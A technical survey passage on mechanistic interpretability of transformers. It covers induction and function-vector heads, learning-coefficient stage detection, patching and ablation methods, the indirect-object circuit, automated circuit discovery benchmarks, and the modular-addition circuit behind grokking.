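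The analysis also explained why changes to the data delayed the phase change. Adding more classes of image slowed only the matching subcircuit, and adding more possible labels slowed only copying. Singh and colleagues tested only small models on an artificial task, so the three parts may not account for the timing of the phase change in language models.

They also found that induction heads are redundant. The model could reach 98 percent accuracy with the strongest one as the only active head in its layer, but it did about as well with that head removed and all the others in place.

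### Function-vector heads

The case that induction heads drive few-shot learning weakened when researchers separated them from a second type of head. In a prompt that lists "hot: cold" and "big: small" and ends with "up:", an induction head has no earlier "up" to match. A *function-vector head* writes a vector that represents the task, here "give the opposite". Adding such vectors to the stream can make a model do the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

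Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled examples and measured how much this helped the model answer correctly. The top 2 percent of heads by this measure did not overlap with the top 2 percent of induction heads in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the others. But in most models, heads in one group typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other group's measure.

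The correlation between induction and function-vector scores affects how to interpret earlier ablations. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) selects heads by their prefix-matching scores alone, and about 3 percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B score at least 0.3. Yin and Steinhardt also saw few-shot accuracy fall when they removed the heads with the highest induction scores. But in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

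The results were reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap between the two effects narrowed as models grew. Both findings can be correct, because induction heads help larger models use repetition in long texts, while function-vector heads matter more for doing a task from examples. In the smallest model, both types had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, so results from small models may not carry over to large ones even when both contain the same kinds of heads.

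In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. These heads might instead do both jobs, with their induction scores falling because their attention becomes more varied. This explanation fits poorly with the harm caused by removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt did not remove induction heads during training, which would test the stepping-stone idea more directly.

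### Finding stages without knowing the circuit

Researchers must already have a hypothesis about the circuit to calculate a prefix-matching score or the restricted and excluded losses developed for grokking. They can calculate the *local learning coefficient* without one. It measures how many ways there are to change a model's weights slightly without making its loss much worse.

Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above a local minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. For one weight w with loss w², the allowed values run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, they run from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 narrows the first range by a factor of 100 and the second by only a factor of 10. A weight that has no effect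 on the loss contributes nothing to λ.

The coefficient is therefore similar to a count of the parameters a model effectively uses. It does not measure how steep the loss is. For example, 100w² has the same coefficient as w², because the factor of 100 narrows the range but does not change how fast it shrinks.

No one can calculate this volume exactly for a language model. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, instead took the weights from a training checkpoint and let them wander at random, with a pull towards low loss and another towards the starting point. The estimate is

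λ ≈ nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start),

where nβ is a constant that sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. If many changes are harmless, the average loss stays low and so does the estimate. The researchers divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

In a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters, this gave five stages:

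| Training steps | Change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and begins to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads develop and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The stage boundaries came from the coefficient alone, so their agreement with the formation of the induction circuit is evidence that the coefficient detects real changes. During the second stage, the heads that later formed the circuit had begun to read from and write to shared directions, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed induction.

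The coefficient does not show what has changed, so researchers still need other measurements to interpret each stage. Hoogland and colleagues could not explain why the coefficient fell while previous-token heads were developing. They expect only large changes to produce visible stages, and they did not show that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies a refined version to single heads, which gives more detail.

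The theory defines the coefficient only at a local minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. The estimate also depends on the settings of the random walk. The walk can diverge if its steps are too large, or move to a better solution if the pull towards its starting point is too weak. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates with a strong enough pull, and they found similar stages in other training runs. Even for this tiny model, estimating the coefficient across all checkpoints took around 200 hours on one graphics processor.

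## Finding circuits by intervention, from 2022

Olsson and colleagues could search for induction heads because they already knew how such heads behave. For most tasks, researchers don't know in advance how the relevant components behave, so they change activations inside the model, see which changes affect the answer, and use the results to identify a circuit.

### Activation patching

Activation patching requires a *clean* prompt on which the model does the task, a *corrupted* prompt that changes the relevant detail, a component to test, and a metric. Take the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The procedure has three steps:

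1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the component's output with its output from the clean run and recompute everything that follows.
3. Compare the metric in the three runs.

Suppose that the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 1.8 after patching. The component restores

(1.8 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 2.8 / 4.0 = 70 percent

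of the difference. The percentages for several components need not add up to 100, because components interact.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) describes patching in this direction, with clean activations inserted into a corrupted run. Most searches for circuits go the other way and insert corrupted activations into a clean run. The two directions can give different results. If the model needs two heads to answer, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back, but corrupting either one destroys it. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings back the whole answer, but corrupting one has no effect.

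The corrupted prompt also determines what the experiment measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that replacing a name with a random one tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than how it produces the right name.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the circuit can still do the task. They must choose what to replace the ablated activations with.

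The simplest choice is to use zeros (*zero ablation*), but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the results noisy.

*Mean ablation* replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies between those prompts and keeps what they share. If every reference prompt repeats a name, the average still contains the information that a name was repeated, which helps with the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names, separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammar.

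*Resample ablation* replaces an activation with the one from another prompt. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, preferred it because more interpretability projects had used it. They also cite Chan and colleagues (2022), who argued that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes a model too far from activations it could have. For example, if a head writes (1, 0) for half of all names and (−1, 0) for the other half, its average output is (0, 0), which it never writes. An activation from another prompt is realistic on its own, but it may be inconsistent with the rest of the current prompt.

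### Path patching

Patching a head's output changes everything downstream, so it does not show which route the effect took. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to isolate a direct route from one head, the sender, to a receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final stream. They first save the activations on an original and a new prompt. They then run the original prompt with the sender's output from the new one, holding all other heads at their original outputs and recomputing the MLPs. This gives the input the receiver would get if only the direct route had changed. Finally, they run the original prompt again, give the receiver this input, and recompute everything after it.

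Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference directly and 1 more by changing a later head's query. Ordinary patching that removes the head's information lowers the difference by 3. Path patching lowers it by 2 along the path to the final residual stream and by 1 along the path to the later head's query.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied a task they call *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which the model should complete a sentence like the one about Mary and John with the name of the person who receives something. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

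The model could solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and giving the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 of its 144 attention heads that do roughly this:

| Type of head | Number | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Word after the first "John" | Records that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and writes its position |
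| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Attends to the word after the first "John" and also signals its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Last word | Attends to the second "John" and steers later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Last word | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last word | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Last word | Mostly copies names after the name movers have been removed |

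Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They used path patching to the final stream to identify the three name movers, which put 59 percent of their attention on the right name on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, they multiplied the stream at each name by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name was among the top five outputs in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

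They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched these heads, the name movers attended more to "John". The S-inhibition heads send information about the position of the first "John" but attend mainly to the second, so earlier heads must have moved the information there. The circuit uses K-composition between previous-token and induction heads, V-composition into the S-inhibition heads and Q-composition into the name movers. Only K-composition was significant in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues.

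To find out what the S-inhibition heads send, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Some of these reversed which *position* to avoid, and some reversed which *name* to avoid:

| | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Reversed name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The logit difference is roughly 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and t is defined the same way for the name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The induction heads help supply the position signal, which is a different role from copying the next token in a repeated sequence.

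Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore explains how attention moves information about names but leaves out computation that the model needs.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The average logit difference is 3.56 for the full model and 0.46 lower for the circuit with everything else mean-ablated, so the circuit keeps 87 percent of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues call this test *faithfulness*.

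A faithful circuit can still omit something the model uses. Suppose that a model contains two identical subcircuits, either of which gives a logit difference of 3. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit. But removing this subcircuit from both the proposed circuit and the model leaves a difference of 0 in the circuit and 3 in the model. *Completeness* requires that

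|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

be small for every set K of the circuit's components. The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues chose K at random or removed a whole type of head. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. This is a clear failure, and the sets mixed heads of several types in ways the researchers could not interpret.

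*Minimality* checks for unnecessary parts. Each head should affect the result when some set of other heads is removed. Every head passed, but for some the effect was only about 1 percent of the original logit difference.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads differed from the model by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. Removing components at random easily showed that it was less complete, so faithfulness alone was not enough to identify the better explanation.

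Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model discards repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives the milk, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4 percent. This supports their account of how the model detects repeated names, although the researchers admit that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit.

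### Automated search

Conmy and colleagues automated the repeated patching, the slowest part of this work. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats heads and MLPs as nodes in a graph, with an edge wherever one component's output can reach another's input through the residual stream. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each node, it replaces the activation on one incoming edge at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt, then measures the KL divergence between the resulting output distribution and the full model's. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

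With τ = 0.05, ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.12, but keeps an edge if removing it would raise the divergence from 0.12 to 0.30. Because ACDC compares each removal with the current graph, small increases can accumulate. Twenty removals that each add 0.02 would raise the divergence by 0.4.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, it missed the negative name movers when the metric was the logit difference, because removing heads that lower the right answer's logit improves that metric. Even with the KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

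ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. If e is the activation on an edge and L the metric, then

change in L ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every edge at once. The method, *edge attribution patching* (EAP), keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. It cannot use the KL divergence from the original model as its metric. This divergence is zero, its minimum, before anything has changed, so all its gradients are zero there.

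The straight-line estimate can be far off. If L = e² and e falls from 3 to 1, the true change is 1 − 9 = −8. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is 6 × (−2) = −12. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27). EAP still matched the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, so a search can rank edges usefully without measuring each one accurately.

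*Integrated gradients* reduce the error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs. In the example, the gradients at 3, 2 and 1 are 6, 4 and 2, and their average of 4 gives the correct change of −8. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applies this to EAP with five steps, which makes it five times slower. The resulting circuits are more reliably faithful than EAP's, even though the edge scores still approximate patching poorly.

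### What the benchmark of 2025 found

Each of these methods had its own tests, which made comparison difficult. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare them on the same prompts and models. They define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a logit difference, C the circuit, N the whole network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the network on this metric, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit.

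Researchers had used "faithfulness" for two goals. Some wanted to find the components that improve performance, and others wanted all the components that affect it, including those that reduce it. MIB therefore has two scores, both calculated over a range of circuit sizes. One is the area under the curve of f, which is higher when circuits perform better. The other is the area between that curve and 1, which measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the network's and is best at 0.

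The table gives this distance on the indirect-object task for two models. The last column is for a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. It shows how often a method ranks an edge in this circuit above one outside it, so higher is better and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
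| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP, resample ablation | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Overall, EAP with integrated gradients over inputs did best. Exact patching did badly in two of the three columns, although it measures the effects that EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues had run it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests one edge at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands at once. Methods that score whole nodes did poorly because including one node brings in all its outgoing edges.

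Later that year, three teams submitted eight methods to a shared task based on MIB. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that combining the scores of several methods worked well, as did discarding edges whose scores change sign between samples of the same task. The gains over the best earlier methods were often small. On GPT-2 small, for example, the distance fell from 0.03 to 0.02, a value exact patching had already reached.

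### Scores that depend on the ablation

A common objection is that a circuit partly reflects the researcher's choice of ablation. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC on the indirect-object task with the same threshold and two kinds of ablation. The circuits averaged 353 edges with resample ablation and 2,195 with zero ablation. With both kinds, the circuits also changed with the arbitrary order in which ACDC visited the heads of a layer. With resample ablation, 608 edges appeared in at least one run, but only 174 appeared in every run.

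There is a good argument for resample ablation, but it does not always give the best results. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. ACDC recovered their circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly when it replaced them with corrupted activations. In MIB, resample ablation gave much better distances than mean ablation for EAP on GPT-2, but the benchmark also evaluates circuits by resample ablation, so the search and the test used the same kind of ablation. On the model with a known circuit, mean ablation was slightly better.

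One reply is that different ablations measure different things, so their results need not agree. If a head writes the same output on every prompt, resampling changes nothing, while zeroing shows whether the model depends on that output. This is reasonable, but it means a circuit has to be reported with its prompts, metric and ablation. Results also depend on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that an EAP circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences has a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Since 0.07 is already poor, these figures reflect a weak circuit as well as weak transfer.

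### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mostly follow "John". The negative name movers also became less negative, and one began to contribute to the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to missing parts, but did not test this.

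When other heads compensate for an ablated component, the ablation understates what that component normally does. Path patching avoids much of this problem for direct effects because it holds the other heads fixed while it changes the sender, so they can't respond. Wang and colleagues found the name movers this way. Removing heads in groups, as in the completeness test, can reveal the backups. But the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of heads, and the failed completeness test suggests that the researchers did not find the whole circuit.

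Some redundancy is present before any component is removed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes evidence from Llama-2 7B that several pathways write the answer in parallel while the model reasons step by step. In such a model, removing one pathway can have little effect even if nothing else changes to compensate.

### Patching part of a vector

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction of an activation to find where it holds a particular variable. This can make a component look important when it normally does nothing.

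Suppose a component writes two numbers, (b, d). The number b is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer reads it. Later layers add 4d to the logit difference, but d is 0 on all real prompts, so the component has no effect on them. Now suppose we patch only the component's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, copying it from a "John" prompt into a "Mary" prompt. The value changes from 1/√2 to −1/√2, which turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The logit difference falls by 4 because the patch has made d nonzero and activated a dormant pathway.

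Patching the whole vector would give (−1, 0) and change nothing, which exposes the error in this case. But this check can also reject a real effect. If the logit difference depends on p − q, and p and q always change together, patching the whole vector changes nothing, while patching p alone correctly shows that p matters. A better test is whether the part that later layers read varies on ordinary prompts, as p does in the second example but d never does in the first. The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for the direction with the largest effect, because it can find such diagonals by itself.

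### Several circuits for one task

Even without these errors, a task may have no single circuit. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits that do the indirect-object task with everything else set to zero, and penalized each new circuit for reusing edges. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both scored the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. The two shared only 96 edges, while two random sets of edges of these sizes would share about 46.

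They attribute this to the number of possible circuits. If five edges contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the answer, then {5}, {1, 4} and {2, 3} all give the same total. A model with tens of thousands of edges has far more such combinations, and a circuit only has to come close enough to the total for the right name to score higher than the wrong one.

Across 20 searches, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common mechanism. However, 20 random selections of edges would almost never share one, and the 11 shared edges alone achieved more than 90 percent accuracy. Three of them achieved 86.7 percent. These three run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), and from that head to the output.

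Head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. The three-edge circuit probably works by counting. With no input to its keys, the head attends equally to every position, so it lowers "John" twice and "Mary" once. In the intact model, the head has the opposite effect and lowers the logit of "Mary" more. If the circuit does work by counting, the three edges can do the task but do not show how the model normally does it.

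When Chen and colleagues prohibited the three edges, they could no longer find accurate circuits for the whole task. They succeeded only after dividing the prompts by the order of the names. But within each group the correct name is always in the same position, so a circuit could select it without detecting that the other name is repeated.

Chen and colleagues also found non-unique circuits without zero ablation, using a method that trains a mask over the edges and sets the removed edges to other activations. Pairs of these circuits overlapped by as little as 6 percent when they had to match only the model's choice between the two names, and by as little as 34 percent when they had to match the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Stricter tests therefore rule out many alternatives but still leave considerable variation.

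Circuits can also be stable without being informative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* finds that circuits made of whole components are consistent across prompts for one task but overlap heavily with circuits for other tasks. Removing them harms performance on other tasks as much as on their own. Removing circuits made of neurons does more task-specific damage, but these circuits vary greatly between prompts, as do circuits built from learned features.

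### What a correct explanation would have to predict

All the circuits above are sets of components. To say that a model *discards the repeated name*, one also has to connect those components with the steps of an algorithm. *Causal abstraction* tests this connection by requiring that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activation in the network.

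Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. To calculate 17 + 25, the algorithm adds 7 and 5 and carries a one to the tens. In 30 + 47, nothing is carried. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but use the carry from 30 + 47, it gives 32 instead of 42. The network should also give 32 when we replace its supposed carry activation on 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The best layer reached 65 percent for Llama-3.1 8B and 44 percent for Gemma-2 2B. Either these models do not have a clean carry variable of the proposed kind in the places tested, or the methods failed to find it.

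The same test gave better results on multiple-choice science questions. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right answer, then looks up its letter. Swapping the position variable worked in up to 84 percent of cases for Llama and 88 percent for Gemma. The most successful method overall, *distributed alignment search*, learns the directions that make the swaps succeed, so it requires the same precautions as patching part of a vector.

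Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that high agreement is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. An algorithm with a single variable called "answer" would pass every swap at the model's last layer without explaining anything. A useful explanation has to divide the task into intermediate steps and predict the effect of changing each one. Even then, it may not be unique. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes an exhaustive search in small networks trained on logical functions. The search found several perfect circuits per network, several interpretations per circuit and several algorithms that passed the causal tests.

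Sun and Toneva therefore test whether two models use the *same* algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then test whether internal representations are harder to match between the two models than between variants of one model. On the indirect-object task, their similarity score averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, but it is not independent confirmation, because Sun and Toneva used those circuits to decide which components they could safely alter.

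## Grokking and the modular addition circuit, 2022–2023

A proposed circuit in GPT-2 is hard to check because researchers don't know in advance which algorithm the model uses and can't try every possible prompt. A small network that does arithmetic has so few inputs that researchers can test it on all of them. In 2022 and 2023, they recovered an algorithm from the weights of such a network and traced how the algorithm had formed during training.

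### Generalization long after memorization

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of operations such as division modulo 97, using some of the equations for training and the rest for testing. In arithmetic modulo 97, whole numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, much as the hours wrap around on a clock. Each number was a separate token, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it.

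Trained on half of the division table, the network got nearly all training equations right in fewer than 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until step 100,000, and its test accuracy approached 100 percent only after almost a million steps. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization *grokking*.

The delay grew quickly when there was less data. For networks trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table in a task that combines permutations of five objects, removing another 1 percent of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. *Weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other changes to training. However, the million-step run used no weight decay, so grokking can happen without it. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize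 within the training budget, even with 95 percent of the table.

Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found that they could trace a circle by adding 8 to each number to get the next. This arrangement hinted at the network's method, but they did not work out how the network used it.

### Progress that the loss does not show

A sudden improvement after a long plateau could mean that training finds the solution by chance, or that it builds the solution gradually without visibly affecting accuracy. Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested these possibilities on *sparse parities* in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). The input is a list of n numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network must learn which k positions matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, and a set with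 two correct positions is no more correlated with the label than one with none.

For most architectures, the error barely changed for a long time and then fell rapidly. Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start in a million runs. If training were a random search, some runs would have succeeded early by luck, and the first step would have been the most likely time for success. The time to success depended heavily on the initial weights and much less on which random examples the network received.

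Their analysis of the gradient explains how training can make steady progress. Suppose a ReLU neuron's weights all start at 1 and training rewards the neuron for correlating with the label. The first update to weight i is then proportional to the average of the label times input xᵢ, with cases where the neuron is inactive counted as zero. If position i is relevant, the label contains xᵢ as a factor, and xᵢ² = 1, so the label times xᵢ is a product of the k − 1 other relevant inputs. If position i is irrelevant, the label times xᵢ is a product of k + 1 inputs. Products of fewer inputs correlate more strongly with whether the neuron is active. For n = 5 and k = 2, the average is 3/16 for a relevant position and −1/16 for an irrelevant one, so the first update raises each of the two relevant weights three times as much as it lowers each of the other three.

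A single neuron of this kind can't represent the parity, and the difference between the two averages is much smaller when n and k are larger. But repeated updates amplify that difference long before the error improves. Barak and colleagues tracked this growth by measuring the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which rose during the plateau. They introduced the term *progress measure* for quantities like this, which predict the time to success. They used a theory of the task to choose what to measure.

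### A one-layer transformer that adds

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) looked for progress measures by reverse engineering a trained network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) developed this work into a full account of how a transformer adds two numbers modulo 113.

The prompt has three tokens, "a b =", and the model gives its answer at "=". The transformer has one layer, with 128 numbers per position in the residual stream, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. It has no layer normalization, so there is no rescaling to complicate path expansion. The researchers trained the model on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. They set the weight decay parameter to 1 and the learning rate to 0.001, so each step shrank every weight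 by 0.1 percent in addition to the usual update. Each step used the whole training set, making it one *epoch*, and training lasted 40,000 epochs. The model soon fitted the training pairs, but its test accuracy approached 100 percent only after around 10,000 epochs.

Two observations simplified the analysis. The attention heads at "=" place less than half a percent of their attention on "=" itself, so their weights on a and b add up to nearly one. Ablating the residual connection around the MLP left accuracy unchanged, so the logits depend almost entirely on the neurons. Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding gives a single 113 × 512 matrix, called L here, that maps neurons to logits.

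### Addition as rotation

The numbers from 0 to P − 1, where P is the modulus, can be placed around a circle, with the number a at angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k is the *frequency*, and counting from 0 to P goes around the circle k times. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. If the sum is P or more, its angle is k full turns past the angle for the sum minus P. The two angles point in the same direction, so no separate step is needed to wrap the sum around.

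The network stores the position on the circle as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. According to Nanda and colleagues, it uses them as follows:

1. The embedding turns the inputs into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values and combine the products:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
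3. For every possible answer c, the matrix L calculates the score
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. L also adds up these scores over several frequencies.

The third step is linear because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store. The score is 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of P and lower otherwise. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) state the general rule in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* that, for a prime P, the correct c maximizes this cosine at any frequency that is not a multiple of P.

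Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. At frequency 1, w is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 has coordinates (−0.901, 0.434) and the number 5 has (−0.223, −0.975). The first identity gives

(−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623,

and the second gives

(0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.782.

These are the coordinates of the number 1. For c = 1, the score is 0.623² + 0.782² = 1. The coordinates of 0 are (1, 0), so its score is 0.623, and 2 gets the same score because it lies equally far from 1 on the other side. With 7 as the modulus, there are only three different frequencies:

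| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores highest with a single frequency, but leads by only 0.377. Using all three frequencies increases the lead to 3.5, because each wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at others.

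The gain from combining frequencies is much larger for P = 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, less than 0.002 below the right answer. Turning that gap into a logit difference of 10 would require multiplying the scores by more than 6,000, and weight decay penalizes the large weights needed to do so. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, which nearly cancels its first score. An answer that is wrong by 16 still scores 0.99 and 0.96 at these two frequencies, but about −0.65 at frequency 52. A few well-chosen frequencies can therefore separate the right answer from all 112 others.

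### How the layers multiply

The second step requires products, which a linear map cannot compute. An attention head can compute them because it multiplies attention weights by values. Let A be the weight on a, so that the weight on b is 1 − A. Suppose that A = ½ + γ(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), where γ is a constant, and that the head's OV circuit outputs cos(wa) for a and cos(wb) for b. The head then writes

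A cos(wa) + (1 − A)cos(wb) = ½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + γ(cos(wa) − cos(wb))².

Expanding the square gives −2γ cos(wa)cos(wb), which is one of the required products, plus two squared terms.

Nanda and colleagues found that formulas of this kind, with a sine term added, explain at least 97.9 percent of the variance in each head's attention weights. This is surprising because the weights come from a softmax, which for two positions is an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores. In this model, however, a straight line explains 97.5 percent of that function's variance, and replacing the curve with the line slightly reduced the test loss.

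Only two of the four heads compute products in this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have nearly identical OV circuits and opposite attention patterns, so when one gives a weight of A to the first number, the other gives it 1 − A. Their combined output is therefore a sum of the values for a and b, without any products. These two heads strengthen the waves from the embedding, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network uses them because weight decay keeps the embedding small.

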